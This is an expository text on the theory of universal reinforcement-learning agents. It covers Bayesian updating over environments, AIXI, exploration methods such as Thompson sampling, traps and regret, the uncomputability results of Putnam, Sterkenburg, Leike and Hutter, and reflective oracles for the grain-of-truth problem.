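An agent that acts needs hypotheses about how its observations depend on its actions. Bayesian updating works almost unchanged for such hypotheses, and the agent still learns to predict what it will observe. But accurate predictions no longer guarantee good decisions, because the agent sees the results of only the actions it takes.

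### Histories, policies and environments

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. In one of Leike's examples, the agent is a robot whose actions are motor movements and messages sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

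The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability π(a|h) of each action a after each history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e|ha) of each percept e after the history h and the action a. Both probabilities can depend on the whole history, so an early mistake can still matter thousands of steps later.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines. Each reads what the other writes and has a private tape for calculations. This suits a chess program, but a real robot is part of the world it acts on, and the world can damage the hardware that computes the robot's policy. The theory in this section does not account for that possibility.

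A policy π and an environment ν together determine the probability of every history. By the chain rule, it is a product in which policy terms and environment terms alternate:

ν^π(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁|a₁) · π(a₂|a₁e₁) · ν(e₂|a₁e₁a₂) · …

The product of the environment terms alone has its own notation:

ν(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁|a₁) · ν(e₂|a₁e₁a₂) · …

The double bar distinguishes this from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose it rains in the morning with probability 0.3, and someone takes an umbrella only after seeing rain. Given that they took an umbrella, the probability that it rained is 1. But taking an umbrella does not cause rain, so the environment term for rain is 0.3 whatever the person does afterwards. An environment specifies how percepts depend on actions but assigns no probabilities to the actions.

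### Why the policy cancels from the posterior

Suppose the agent has a prior weight w(ν) for each environment. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior weight of ν after the history h as w(ν)ν^π(h), divided by the sum of the same expression over all environments. Every term of that sum contains the same policy factors π(a₁) · π(a₂|a₁e₁) · …, and so does the numerator. They cancel, which leaves

w(ν|h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ)/ξ(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ),

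where ξ(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ) is the sum of w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ) over all environments.

The posterior therefore depends on which actions the agent took but not on how likely it was to take them. For example, suppose two environments have equal prior weight. Drug A cures a patient with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second, while drug B cures with probability 0.6 in both. If a doctor gives A and the patient recovers, the first environment's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3. If the doctor gives B, that weight stays at 1/2. Both results are the same whether the doctor always gives that drug or chooses it by tossing a coin.

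The cancellation requires the policy to be the same in every environment. The agent's own policy meets this condition because it can respond to the environment only through the history, but the policy of someone who knows more about the environment may not. Consider an agent with a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky action, which fixes the reward at every step from then on at 1 in the good environment G and 0 in the bad environment B. The agent gives G a prior weight of 0.4. If it sees an expert who knows the environment take the risky action, it should conclude that the environment is G, because the expert would have chosen the safe action in B.

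If the agent drew the same conclusion from its own actions, it would expect a reward of 1 from taking the risk and would always take it, even though the true probability of a reward would still be 0.4. When an agent compares possible actions, it must therefore treat each one as a choice and update the weights of the environments only when the next percept arrives.

### Discounted value and the Bayes-optimal policy

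To compare policies, the agent adds up future rewards. An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so it multiplies the reward at step t by a discount weight γₜ, where all the weights together have a finite sum. Let Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … be the total weight from step t on. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (the expectation of γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …)/Γₜ.

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a constant reward of 0.5 has value 0.5. The usual choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the next reward has a tenth of the remaining weight and the next 44 rewards together have just over 99 per cent, so the effective horizon for an error of 1 per cent is 44 steps.

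Let V_opt(ν, h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve in ν after h. With geometric discounting, it satisfies

V_opt(ν, h) = max over a of Σₑ ν(e|ha) · [(1 − γ)r + γV_opt(ν, hae)],

where Σₑ is a sum over all percepts e, and r is the reward in e. The formula takes the maximum over actions because the agent chooses them, and the average over percepts because it does not. Applying it repeatedly produces a tree of alternating choices and averages. For a known environment, Hutter regards this as ordinary decision theory.

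If the environment is unknown, the agent can use the mixture ξ in place of ν. A policy that maximizes V(π, ξ, h) after every history h is Bayes-optimal for the prior w. This policy accounts for the value of information, because V_opt(ξ, hae) uses the weights the agent would have after seeing e.

### AIXI, term by term

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior. After a history h, it takes the action a that maximizes

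Σₑ ξ(e|ha) · [(1 − γ)r + γV_opt(ξ, hae)],

where ξ is the mixture

ξ(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ) = Σᵢ 2^(−K(i)) νᵢ(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ).

| Part of the formula | Meaning | Earlier result it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| νᵢ | environment i on a list of all lower semicomputable environments | a program can list all monotone machines, which here also read the actions from a separate tape |
| 2^(−K(i)) | prior weight of environment i | by the Kraft inequality, the weights add up to at most 1 |
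| Σᵢ | the universal mixture | the mixture dominates every environment on the list |
| the forecast for e after ha | ξ for the history including e, divided by ξ for the history before it | Bayesian updating: this ratio is the posterior average of the environments' forecasts |
| Σₑ and V_opt | the average over the next percept and the value of what follows | the chain rule, applied one step at a time |

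Solomonoff's theory has no rewards, discounting or maximum over actions. As with M, an equivalent mixture is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that print the percepts e₁…eₜ while reading the actions a₁…aₜ.

Hutter presents AIXI partly as a definition of the problem artificial intelligence has to solve. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, since a program could search every possible game. Driving a car would still be hard, because nobody has stated exactly what the task is. AIXI provides such a statement for any task that comes with rewards, although no program can compute AIXI's actions.

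Some of the environments on the list stop producing percepts, for the same reason that some programs for M stop printing. The formula adds nothing for the missing probability, so AIXI treats the end of the interaction like a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3.

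Subtracting 3 from both rewards reverses the agent's choice here, though it would not affect the choice between policies if the interaction could not end. The values become −2 and −1/3, so the agent prefers the dangerous action because ending the interaction stops its losses. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 can therefore affect which actions AIXI chooses.

### The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure

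Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is the average value of a policy over all environments, weighted by the prior:

Υ(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · V(π, νᵢ, ε),

where ε is the empty history. They used weights of 2^(−K(ν)) over the computable environments, so success in a simple environment counts for more than success in a complicated one. In the example with G and B as the only environments, always choosing the safe action scores 0.5 and taking the risk at once scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

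Value is linear in the environment, so Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ, ε). AIXI maximizes this quantity by definition, so it has the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. With a different prior, its score can be close to the lowest possible. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the list includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0.

Learning that takes longer than the effective horizon adds little to a policy's score on this measure. Leike points out that a policy can score almost as high as AIXI by memorizing what AIXI would do for the first k steps. With γ = 0.9, a policy that used a finite table of AIXI's responses to all histories of up to 44 steps would score within 0.01 of the maximum, whatever it did afterwards.

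### An agent learns the value of its own policy

The convergence results for prediction carry over to agents as long as the policy stays fixed. Suppose the true environment μ has positive prior weight and the agent follows the policy π. Then with probability 1,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h grows.

This is on-policy value convergence. The proof takes three steps.

1. The probability of a history under ξ and π is at least w(μ) times its probability under μ and π, because both contain the same policy factors. So ξ with π dominates μ with π.
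2. Dominance implies strong merging, so the total variation distance between the predicted and true futures tends to 0.
3. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most the total variation distance.

Weak merging is enough if the effective horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting, because rewards beyond the horizon hardly affect the value.

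The theorem applies to any policy, including AIXI's, so AIXI's estimate of its own future reward becomes accurate. But the theorem does not relate that reward to V_opt(μ, h), the value of the best policy. An agent that underestimates another policy's value may never try that policy and so never correct the estimate.

### The safe action and the risky action

The example with the safe and the risky action shows how large the loss can be. Before the agent takes the risk, it has these options:

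| Policy | Value in G | Value in B | Expected value with a weight of 0.4 on G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| risk at once | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| risk after n safe steps | 0.5 + 0.5γⁿ | 0.5 − 0.5γⁿ | 0.5 − 0.1γⁿ |

The Bayes-optimal agent chooses the safe action and receives 0.5. Both environments give this reward with certainty, so the weight of G stays at 0.4. The agent therefore faces the same decision at every step and never takes the risk. It correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 from the first step, but if the environment is G, it forever forgoes half the reward it could have had. More data cannot help, because the safe action produces the same data in both environments.

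The agent has calculated correctly. Given its prior, 0.5 is the highest expected value available, and in B its choice is the best possible. It would take the risk if the weight of G were above 0.5, but it would then lose everything in B.

The result depends on the risk being irreversible. If the agent could return to the safe action after a single bad step, trying the risky action would have an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5γ. With γ = 0.9 this is 0.67, so the agent would try it at once and learn which environment it was in. A Bayes-optimal agent explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than exploring loses.

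### Orseau's result

No policy can be optimal from the first step in every environment, because an action that is right in G is wrong in B. Hutter originally showed that AIXI meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proved that every policy meets this standard when the class contains all computable environments. For any policy π and any other policy, there is an environment that reproduces a history after which the two act differently. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent took π's action and 0 at every step if it didn't, so the other policy does worse there.

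Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard. A policy π is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

V_opt(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h grows,

where h results from π acting in μ. The agent may perform badly at first but must eventually learn to act as well as someone who knows the environment.

The French computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayes-optimal policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments. His proof uses an environment μ that has no permanent trap. Action β gives a reward of 0.5, and action α starts a detour that gives a reward of 0 and eventually leads back to the start. A detour that begins at step t lasts so long that the rewards after it have at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight.

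1. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent took the detour infinitely often. Whenever it started one at step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t.
2. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate of that value, V_opt(ξ, h), would also tend to 0 at these steps.
3. But the agent could always choose β instead, which is worth 0.5 in μ. Since μ is deterministic and correct, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. So V_opt(ξ, h) is at least 0.5w, which contradicts step 2.

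The agent therefore stops taking α after some step t₀. Now consider another computable environment that behaves like μ until t₀ and gives a reward of 1 for α from then on. The agent has the same experiences in both, so it continues to choose β and its value stays 0.5 below the optimum forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent settles on a strategy that seems good enough to make further exploration a waste.

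The result does not hold for every class of environments. Leike cites a theorem by Hutter about Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the last observation and action. A Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in these processes if they have finitely many states, every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and the effective horizon keeps growing. Exploring everything then takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible share of the horizon.

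### Added exploration

To be asymptotically optimal in general environments, an agent has to keep exploring forever. For example, a path may be blocked at first and open at some unknown step k. Even after finding it blocked a thousand times, the agent has to check again, and a check may have to last a whole effective horizon before any reward appears. If the path never opens, each check is a mistake. Lattimore and Hutter used this reasoning in 2011 to prove that no deterministic policy can make the shortfall tend to 0 in every computable environment. The positive results use weaker forms of convergence that allow occasional periods of poor performance.

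Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to the Bayes-optimal policy. It calculates how much information about the environment it could expect to gain within the effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold εₜ, which slowly falls to 0, it ignores rewards for a whole horizon and gathers as much information as possible. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again. In the safe-and-risky example, taking the risk would yield 0.97 bits of information, so BayesExp takes it as soon as the threshold is below that.

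BayesExp is asymptotically optimal on average over time in any countable class that contains the true environment, provided that the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, as it does with discount weights of 1/t², each exploration phase would take up a fixed share of the time so far, and the average shortfall would not tend to 0.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent follows the best policy for whichever remaining environment has the highest optimal value. The argument for optimism is simplest when there are N deterministic environments, including the true one, μ. As long as the percepts match the chosen environment, the agent receives that environment's optimal value, which is at least V_opt(μ, h) because μ was also available. When a percept does not match, the agent discards the environment and chooses another. This can happen at most N − 1 times,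 after which the agent acts optimally.

In random environments, a single percept rarely rules out a hypothesis, so the agent needs a threshold for when a hypothesis is improbable enough to discard. The counting argument also gives no bound for the class of all computable environments, because there may always be a remaining environment in which an untried plan would earn a reward of 1. Leike credits Peter Sunehag and Hutter with proving that optimism can achieve asymptotic optimality. In the safe-and-risky example, an optimist takes the risk at the first step, since G offers 1 and B only 0.5.

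### Thompson sampling

Another method, Thompson sampling, comes from the statistician William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for choosing between treatments. The agent draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected shortfall of this policy tends to 0, assuming only that the true environment belongs to a countable class and has positive prior weight. Unlike the theorem about BayesExp, this result needs no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

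Leike's thesis gives an intuitive explanation for deterministic environments. If the sampled environment predicts more reward than the true one can give, following its policy yields less reward than predicted, and the environment loses its weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight as long as the agent follows its policy, because that policy avoids the actions that would refute it. But the weight of the true environment does not tend to 0, so the agent keeps sampling it from time to time. The true environment's policy then yields more reward than the other environment allows, which refutes that environment. The proof for random environments uses a statistical argument instead.

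The shortfall does not tend to 0 with probability 1. In one of Leike's examples, the agent never stops drawing false environments in which a blocked path has opened, though it draws them less and less often, and it loses some reward each time it goes to check.

Thompson sampling can also do much worse than the Bayes-optimal agent over a limited period. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. Machine 1 always pays 0.99, one of the other 1,000 always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 plays, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with machine 1 and earns 10 units less than someone who knows the best machine. An agent that draws a new environment before every play tries the other machines one by one and earns about 500 less on average. Once it finds the best machine, it earns 0.01 more per play than an agent that stays with machine 1, but it would need about 49,000 plays beyond the first 1,000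 to catch up.

### Regret and recoverable environments

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so it leaves out any damage already done. Regret includes that damage because it is measured from the start. The regret of a policy after m steps is the expected total reward of the best policy over those steps minus the policy's own. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step tends to 0.

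Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling achieves this in recoverable environments. To define recoverability, they compare an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has followed the worst policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onwards tends to 0 as t grows. The result also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

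Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability a strong assumption. Its horizon stays fixed, so the value lost while recovering from a mistake has to shrink over time. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t, and environments with finitely many states are then recoverable if some policy leads from each state to every other in finite expected time.

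### Why traps make the aim disputable

The safe-and-risky example is not recoverable, and no method of exploration can change this. Suppose an agent first takes the risk at step T. In G, it loses 0.5 at each of the T − 1 steps before that. In B, it loses 0.5 at step T and at every later step. After m steps, the two regrets add up to 0.5m, whatever T is. If the agent chooses T at random, the expected regrets also add up to 0.5m. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.25m in G or in B.

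Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, is possible here, but only for agents that take the risk. A cautious agent is not asymptotically optimal in G, because it receives 0.5 when it could still get 1. An agent that takes the risk in B meets the standard even though it receives 0 forever, because no policy could now do better. Leike quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap because any of them might lead to a reward.

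The conflict is sharper if G has a prior weight of only 0.001. Thompson sampling draws G in one of every thousand samples on average, so it eventually takes the risk with probability 1. Its expected reward per step under the prior is then 0.001, compared with 0.5 for an agent that stays safe. The Thompson sampling agent is still the better one by the criterion of asymptotic optimality.

One defence of the standard is that 0.001 is only a prior weight. Another agent might start with 0.9, and neither could find out which of them was right without taking the risk. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on such weights, and Leike considers it the only objective standard for general environments that is neither trivial nor impossible to meet. He also accepts that it ignores any finite period, however long, which fits badly with discounting, where the near future gets most of the weight. He would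 prefer guarantees about finite periods, but these are impossible without further assumptions about the environment, and he leaves open what a good standard would be.

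## Why no universal predictor or agent is computable

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI. Any other universal predictor would also be uncomputable, because every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern. Researchers disagree about whether approaching the right forecasts in the limit is enough. AIXI has the further problem that it gives no weight to any world containing another agent like itself.

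### Putnam's two conditions

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963 as an objection to Carnap's search for formal rules of induction. Sterkenburg restates it as two conditions on a universal predictor:

1. The predictor learns every computable pattern, so on any computable sequence the probability it gives to the correct next bit tends to 1.
2. The predictor is computable.

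No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. As in the proof that no computable measure dominates all the others, a program can calculate the predictor's forecasts and always print the less probable bit, or either bit if the probabilities are nearly equal. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives its next bit a probability above 2/3, so it never learns the pattern.

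Laplace's rule, for example, gives both bits equal probability at the start, and the program can choose 1. The rule then gives another 1 probability 2/3, so the program chooses 0. After the bits 10, the probabilities are equal again. If the program always chooses 1 in a tie, it prints 101010…, and Laplace's rule loses at least one bit per step on a sequence with a simple pattern. We could add the alternating sequence to the rule's hypotheses, but the new predictor would have its own adversarial sequence.

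This sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only the predictor's program and a few fixed instructions. Shane Legg used the same construction in 2006 to show that a computable predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity or more.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction on the grounds that it succeeds whenever any method does, and Sterkenburg considers a similar defence for universal predictors. On this view, a universal predictor need not succeed on everything that nature could produce. People can only use computable predictors, so it would be enough to do nearly as well as each of those. A mixture of all computable measures achieves this, because its regret relative to each one is bounded. But the mixture can't be computable, so people can't use it either. If it were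 computable, it would lose more than half a bit per step on its own adversarial sequence, while a computable predictor with that sequence built in would lose nothing, which contradicts the bound on regret.

### Why M's forecasts are harder to compute than M

Moving from measures to semimeasures does not fully remove the conflict. M belongs to the class that it dominates, but its forecasts are ratios, and Sterkenburg has a short proof that no program can approximate all of them from below.

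1. The sequence 111… is computable, so M's forecast for another 1 tends to 1 along it. By approximating the forecasts after 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel, the program eventually finds a run of 1s after which the forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2. It prints this run and then a 0.
2. What it has printed so far, followed by 1s forever, is also a computable sequence. The program can therefore find another run of 1s after which the forecast exceeds 1/2, print it, and add another 0.
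3. Repeating this gives a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which had a probability below 1/2 under M. But on a computable sequence M's forecasts for the correct bit tend to 1, which is a contradiction.

The program only has to confirm that a forecast exceeds 1/2, which it can do if the approximations to that forecast never fall. But an approximation to M's actual forecast can exceed 1/2 and later fall back, so the program might add a 0 where M expects a 0.

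Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, had already proved the result with a longer argument. The argument relies on M's failure to learn some sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. If a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, we could build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that copies M's forecasts for the other bits and predicts the repeated ones with certainty. M would dominate this semimeasure and therefore learn the repetition, which is a contradiction.

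In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) adopted Sterkenburg's proof and collected their results. The table uses the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. A program with a halting oracle can approximate any Δ₃ function in the limit, but an ordinary program can approximate only some of them.

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast after a string |
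| --- | --- | --- |
| M | lower semicomputable, not computable | limit computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| M with Solomonoff's normalization | limit computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable | limit computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| measure mixture | Π₂, not limit computable | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ |
| measure mixture, normalized | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ |

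Gács's method produces the measure mixture from M by removing every program whose output is finite. To show how much harder the mixture is to compute than M, Leike and Hutter design a special universal machine. For each n, one of its programs prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs a search that prints another 0 at each success. The search can run program n on the inputs 0, 1, 2, … in turn and print a 0 each time program n halts, so the output is infinite exactly when program n is total.

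Apart from these programs, the machine treats 0s and 1s symmetrically. The measure mixture therefore gives 11110 and 00001 the same probability unless program 3 is total, in which case 11110 gets an extra 1/32. If a program could approximate both probabilities in the limit, it could determine in the limit whether program 3 is total. The same method would work for every program n, but no program can identify the total programs even in the limit. The negative results for the measure mixture hold only for specially chosen universal machines such as this one.

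### Whether approximation in the limit is enough

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of prediction or action to be limit computable, because an ideal that an ordinary machine could not approximate would be useless as a guide to practice. M's forecasts meet this requirement, since an anytime algorithm can approximate them.

Sterkenburg considers what happens if we accept every limit-computable predictor as legitimate. A universal predictor should then do nearly as well as each of them. But a machine with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable predictor, so it can also construct the predictor's adversarial sequence. This sequence is itself limit computable, so no limit-computable predictor learns all limit-computable sequences. Stronger oracles give the same result at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Where a level consists of functions with approximations from below,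 the proof with runs of 1s replaces Putnam's. Sterkenburg concludes that the two conditions conflict at every level.

He also points out that anyone using such a predictor has to stop the approximation at some point, because a forecast must be ready before the next bit arrives. If the rule is to stop after 2ᵗ steps when predicting bit t, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Any other computable stopping rule has the same problem, and nobody can follow an uncomputable one.

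This objection limits what the defenders can claim. M is limit computable, so for any fixed record, a program given more computing time eventually approximates M well. But each new bit creates a new record, and no computable schedule gives the program enough time for every record on every computable sequence, so no such program has M's guarantee.

Sterkenburg rejects the defence of M as the best available compromise between the two conditions, because M falls short of both. He argues that if they really are requirements, there is no universal predictor. He adds that someone who gives up computability altogether could use a plain mixture of all computable measures, whose forecasts always add up to 1.

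### Exact AIXI and ties between actions

AIXI is uncomputable no matter which universal machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter prove this by assuming that AIXI's policy is computable and constructing an environment that predicts its actions and punishes it for them.

1. A computable environment could then calculate AIXI's next action, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes it, and give a reward of 1 forever once the agent has done anything else.
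2. This environment has some positive prior weight w. In it, AIXI receives 0 at every step, so by on-policy convergence its estimate of its own future reward tends to 0.
3. As in Orseau's proof, the environment's posterior weight never falls below w. A policy that deviates is therefore always worth at least w by AIXI's own estimate, and AIXI's estimate for its best policy can't tend to 0.

The next table shows how uncomputable the agents are. "Halting" means that one could use some policy of this kind to decide which programs halt. "Totality" means the same for the harder problem of deciding which programs are total.

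| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| knows a computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| knows a lower semicomputable environment | Δ₃, totality | limit computable, halting |
| AIXI | Δ₃, halting | limit computable, halting |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value | Δ₄, totality | Δ₃, totality |

The halting and totality results hold for specially constructed environments or universal machines.

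Ties make exact optimality harder. A program can approximate the value of each action in the limit, and if one action is better than the other, the approximations eventually rank them correctly. Suppose, however, that the approximations for action α are 0.5 + 1/k at even stages k and 0.5 − 1/k at odd stages, while those for β stay at 0.5. Both values are 0.5, so either action is optimal, but the action with the higher estimate changes at every stage. A policy has to specify one action, and a program that always picks the one with the higher current estimate never settles on either.

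Detecting a tie can also require answering a hard question. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the agent first observes an encoded number n. Action β then gives a reward of 1 forever. If we again use program n for the test, α gives the same reward provided that program n halts on an input i, which the environment has chosen at random and hidden from the agent. Otherwise the interaction ends without a reward. Every i has positive probability, so α is as good as β only if program n halts on every input. An optimal agent that chooses α in a tie therefore chooses it exactly when program n halts on every input, and no program can find this policy in the limit.

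Accepting a small loss removes the problem. For example, a program can keep its current choice until another action's approximate value is higher by more than 0.001. The approximations converge, so the program switches actions only finitely many times. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses over all future steps reduce the value by at most 0.01. Leike and Hutter point out that the allowed loss ε can shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate, so the policy's value converges to the optimum.

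Their paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the bounds the paper lists for exact AIXI don't prove this. They place AIXI within Δ₃ and show that, for some universal machines, it is at least as hard as the halting problem. A limit-computable policy could meet both bounds. The proof based on totality concerns an agent in a special environment, so it may not apply to AIXI, whose mixture is only one of many semicomputable environments.

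Hutter's original definition of value adds a further level of incomputability. It takes the rewards in histories that last for m steps and lets m grow, which excludes rewards in histories that end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction, while action β gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. An agent that uses this definition chooses β, although α gives a hundred times the reward. The definition in the previous section counts every reward the agent receives, so an agent that uses it chooses α. That definition also makes a near-optimal version of AIXI limit computable.

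### A world that contains another AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable environments, which exclude some environments that contain a second AIXI. In one such environment, the agent's actions determine what the second AIXI observes, and the agent observes the second AIXI's actions. This environment is deterministic, so it is a measure. Every lower semicomputable measure is computable, so if this environment were one of AIXI's hypotheses, a program could compute AIXI's response to any history. That is impossible because AIXI is uncomputable. The environment therefore has a prior weight of 0, which Bayesian updating cannot raise.

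Game theory has a similar problem. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. They assumed that each player knows the game and that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others follow. A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the other players are Bayesian too, because each player's hypotheses must include policies that are optimal given hypotheses about that player.

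Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Policy t cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Another policy never defects first. Whatever prior a player has over these policies, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect. This response is one of these policies, so two such players have a grain of truth, and they end up cooperating forever or defecting forever.

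Adding tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this property, because a best response to the larger set of policies may be outside that set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the same class.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about randomized programs. A query asks whether program T prints 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle, so some queries are about the oracle's own answers. The answers have to follow two rules:

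- If T prints 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer, even at random. These cases arise when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, or when T sometimes fails to print anything.

Random answers prevent a paradox when a machine queries the oracle about its own output. Suppose T queries whether T prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes with probability greater than 1/2, T would print 0 more often than 1, and the rules would require the oracle to answer no. If it answered no with probability greater than 1/2, the rules would require it to answer yes. To be consistent, the oracle must give each answer with probability 1/2, so T prints each bit with probability 1/2.

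The oracle also lets a program turn any semimeasure's forecasts into probabilities that add up to 1, by varying p and finding where the answers change from yes to no. The mixture of all environments that are computable with the oracle is then computable with the oracle, so it belongs to the same class as the environments it combines.

The same is true of the Bayes-optimal policy. Let V(α) and V(β) be the best values available after actions α and β. A program with the oracle can print 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when α is better. For example, if the values are 0.7 and 0.5, this probability is 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, and takes α if so and β if not. In a tie the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are optimal, so the agent never has to detect the ties that made exact AIXI harder to compute.

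An ordinary program can find a reflective oracle in the limit. At stage k, it looks for answers to the first k queries, each a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Running the programs in those queries for k steps is enough to check whether the answers are consistent so far. The program then tries to extend them to stage k + 1 and backtracks if it can't. Each set of answers has only finitely many extensions, so the program returns to each stage only finitely often, and the answers settle. It follows that a reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide halting, even though the oracles answer questions about what programs print.

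The result does not refute Sterkenburg's claim, because the programs that use a given reflective oracle do not form a level of the arithmetical hierarchy. His objection about when to stop also still applies, since anyone who runs the search has to act before its answers have settled. The construction also assumes that all agents use the same oracle.

Bayesian agents can settle on poor play when they don't know what game they are in, even if their priors give positive weight to the truth (a "grain of truth"). Leike and colleagues use matching pennies, in which one agent wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds, although either could win every round against the other's policy. Under each agent's prior, any departure from its habit probably leads to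 a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries anything else or collects the evidence that would reveal the truth.

Thompson sampling avoids this. If all the agents use it, the probability that each one's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1, even in an unknown game. The guarantee covers only situations that arise in play, so an agent may still respond badly to a move that its opponents never make.

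### Agents that predict their own actions

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends reflective oracles from bits to larger alphabets, with separate types for actions and percepts. It also uses them to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. AIXI has no such beliefs, because its hypotheses assign probabilities to percepts but not to actions.

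*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* centers on self-prediction. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each describing the agent together with its surroundings. The hypothesis class includes all computable universes and, thanks to reflective oracles, universes that contain other agents of the same kind. Two such agents can therefore predict each other, including each other's predictions.

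As a result, an agent's own action can be evidence about the rest of the world before any percept arrives. A Solomonoff prior strengthens this effect because it favors universes with shorter descriptions, and similar agents take fewer bits to describe together. If two unrelated agents each need a 1,000-bit program, describing both takes about 2,000 bits, whereas describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. The universe with copies therefore starts with far more weight.

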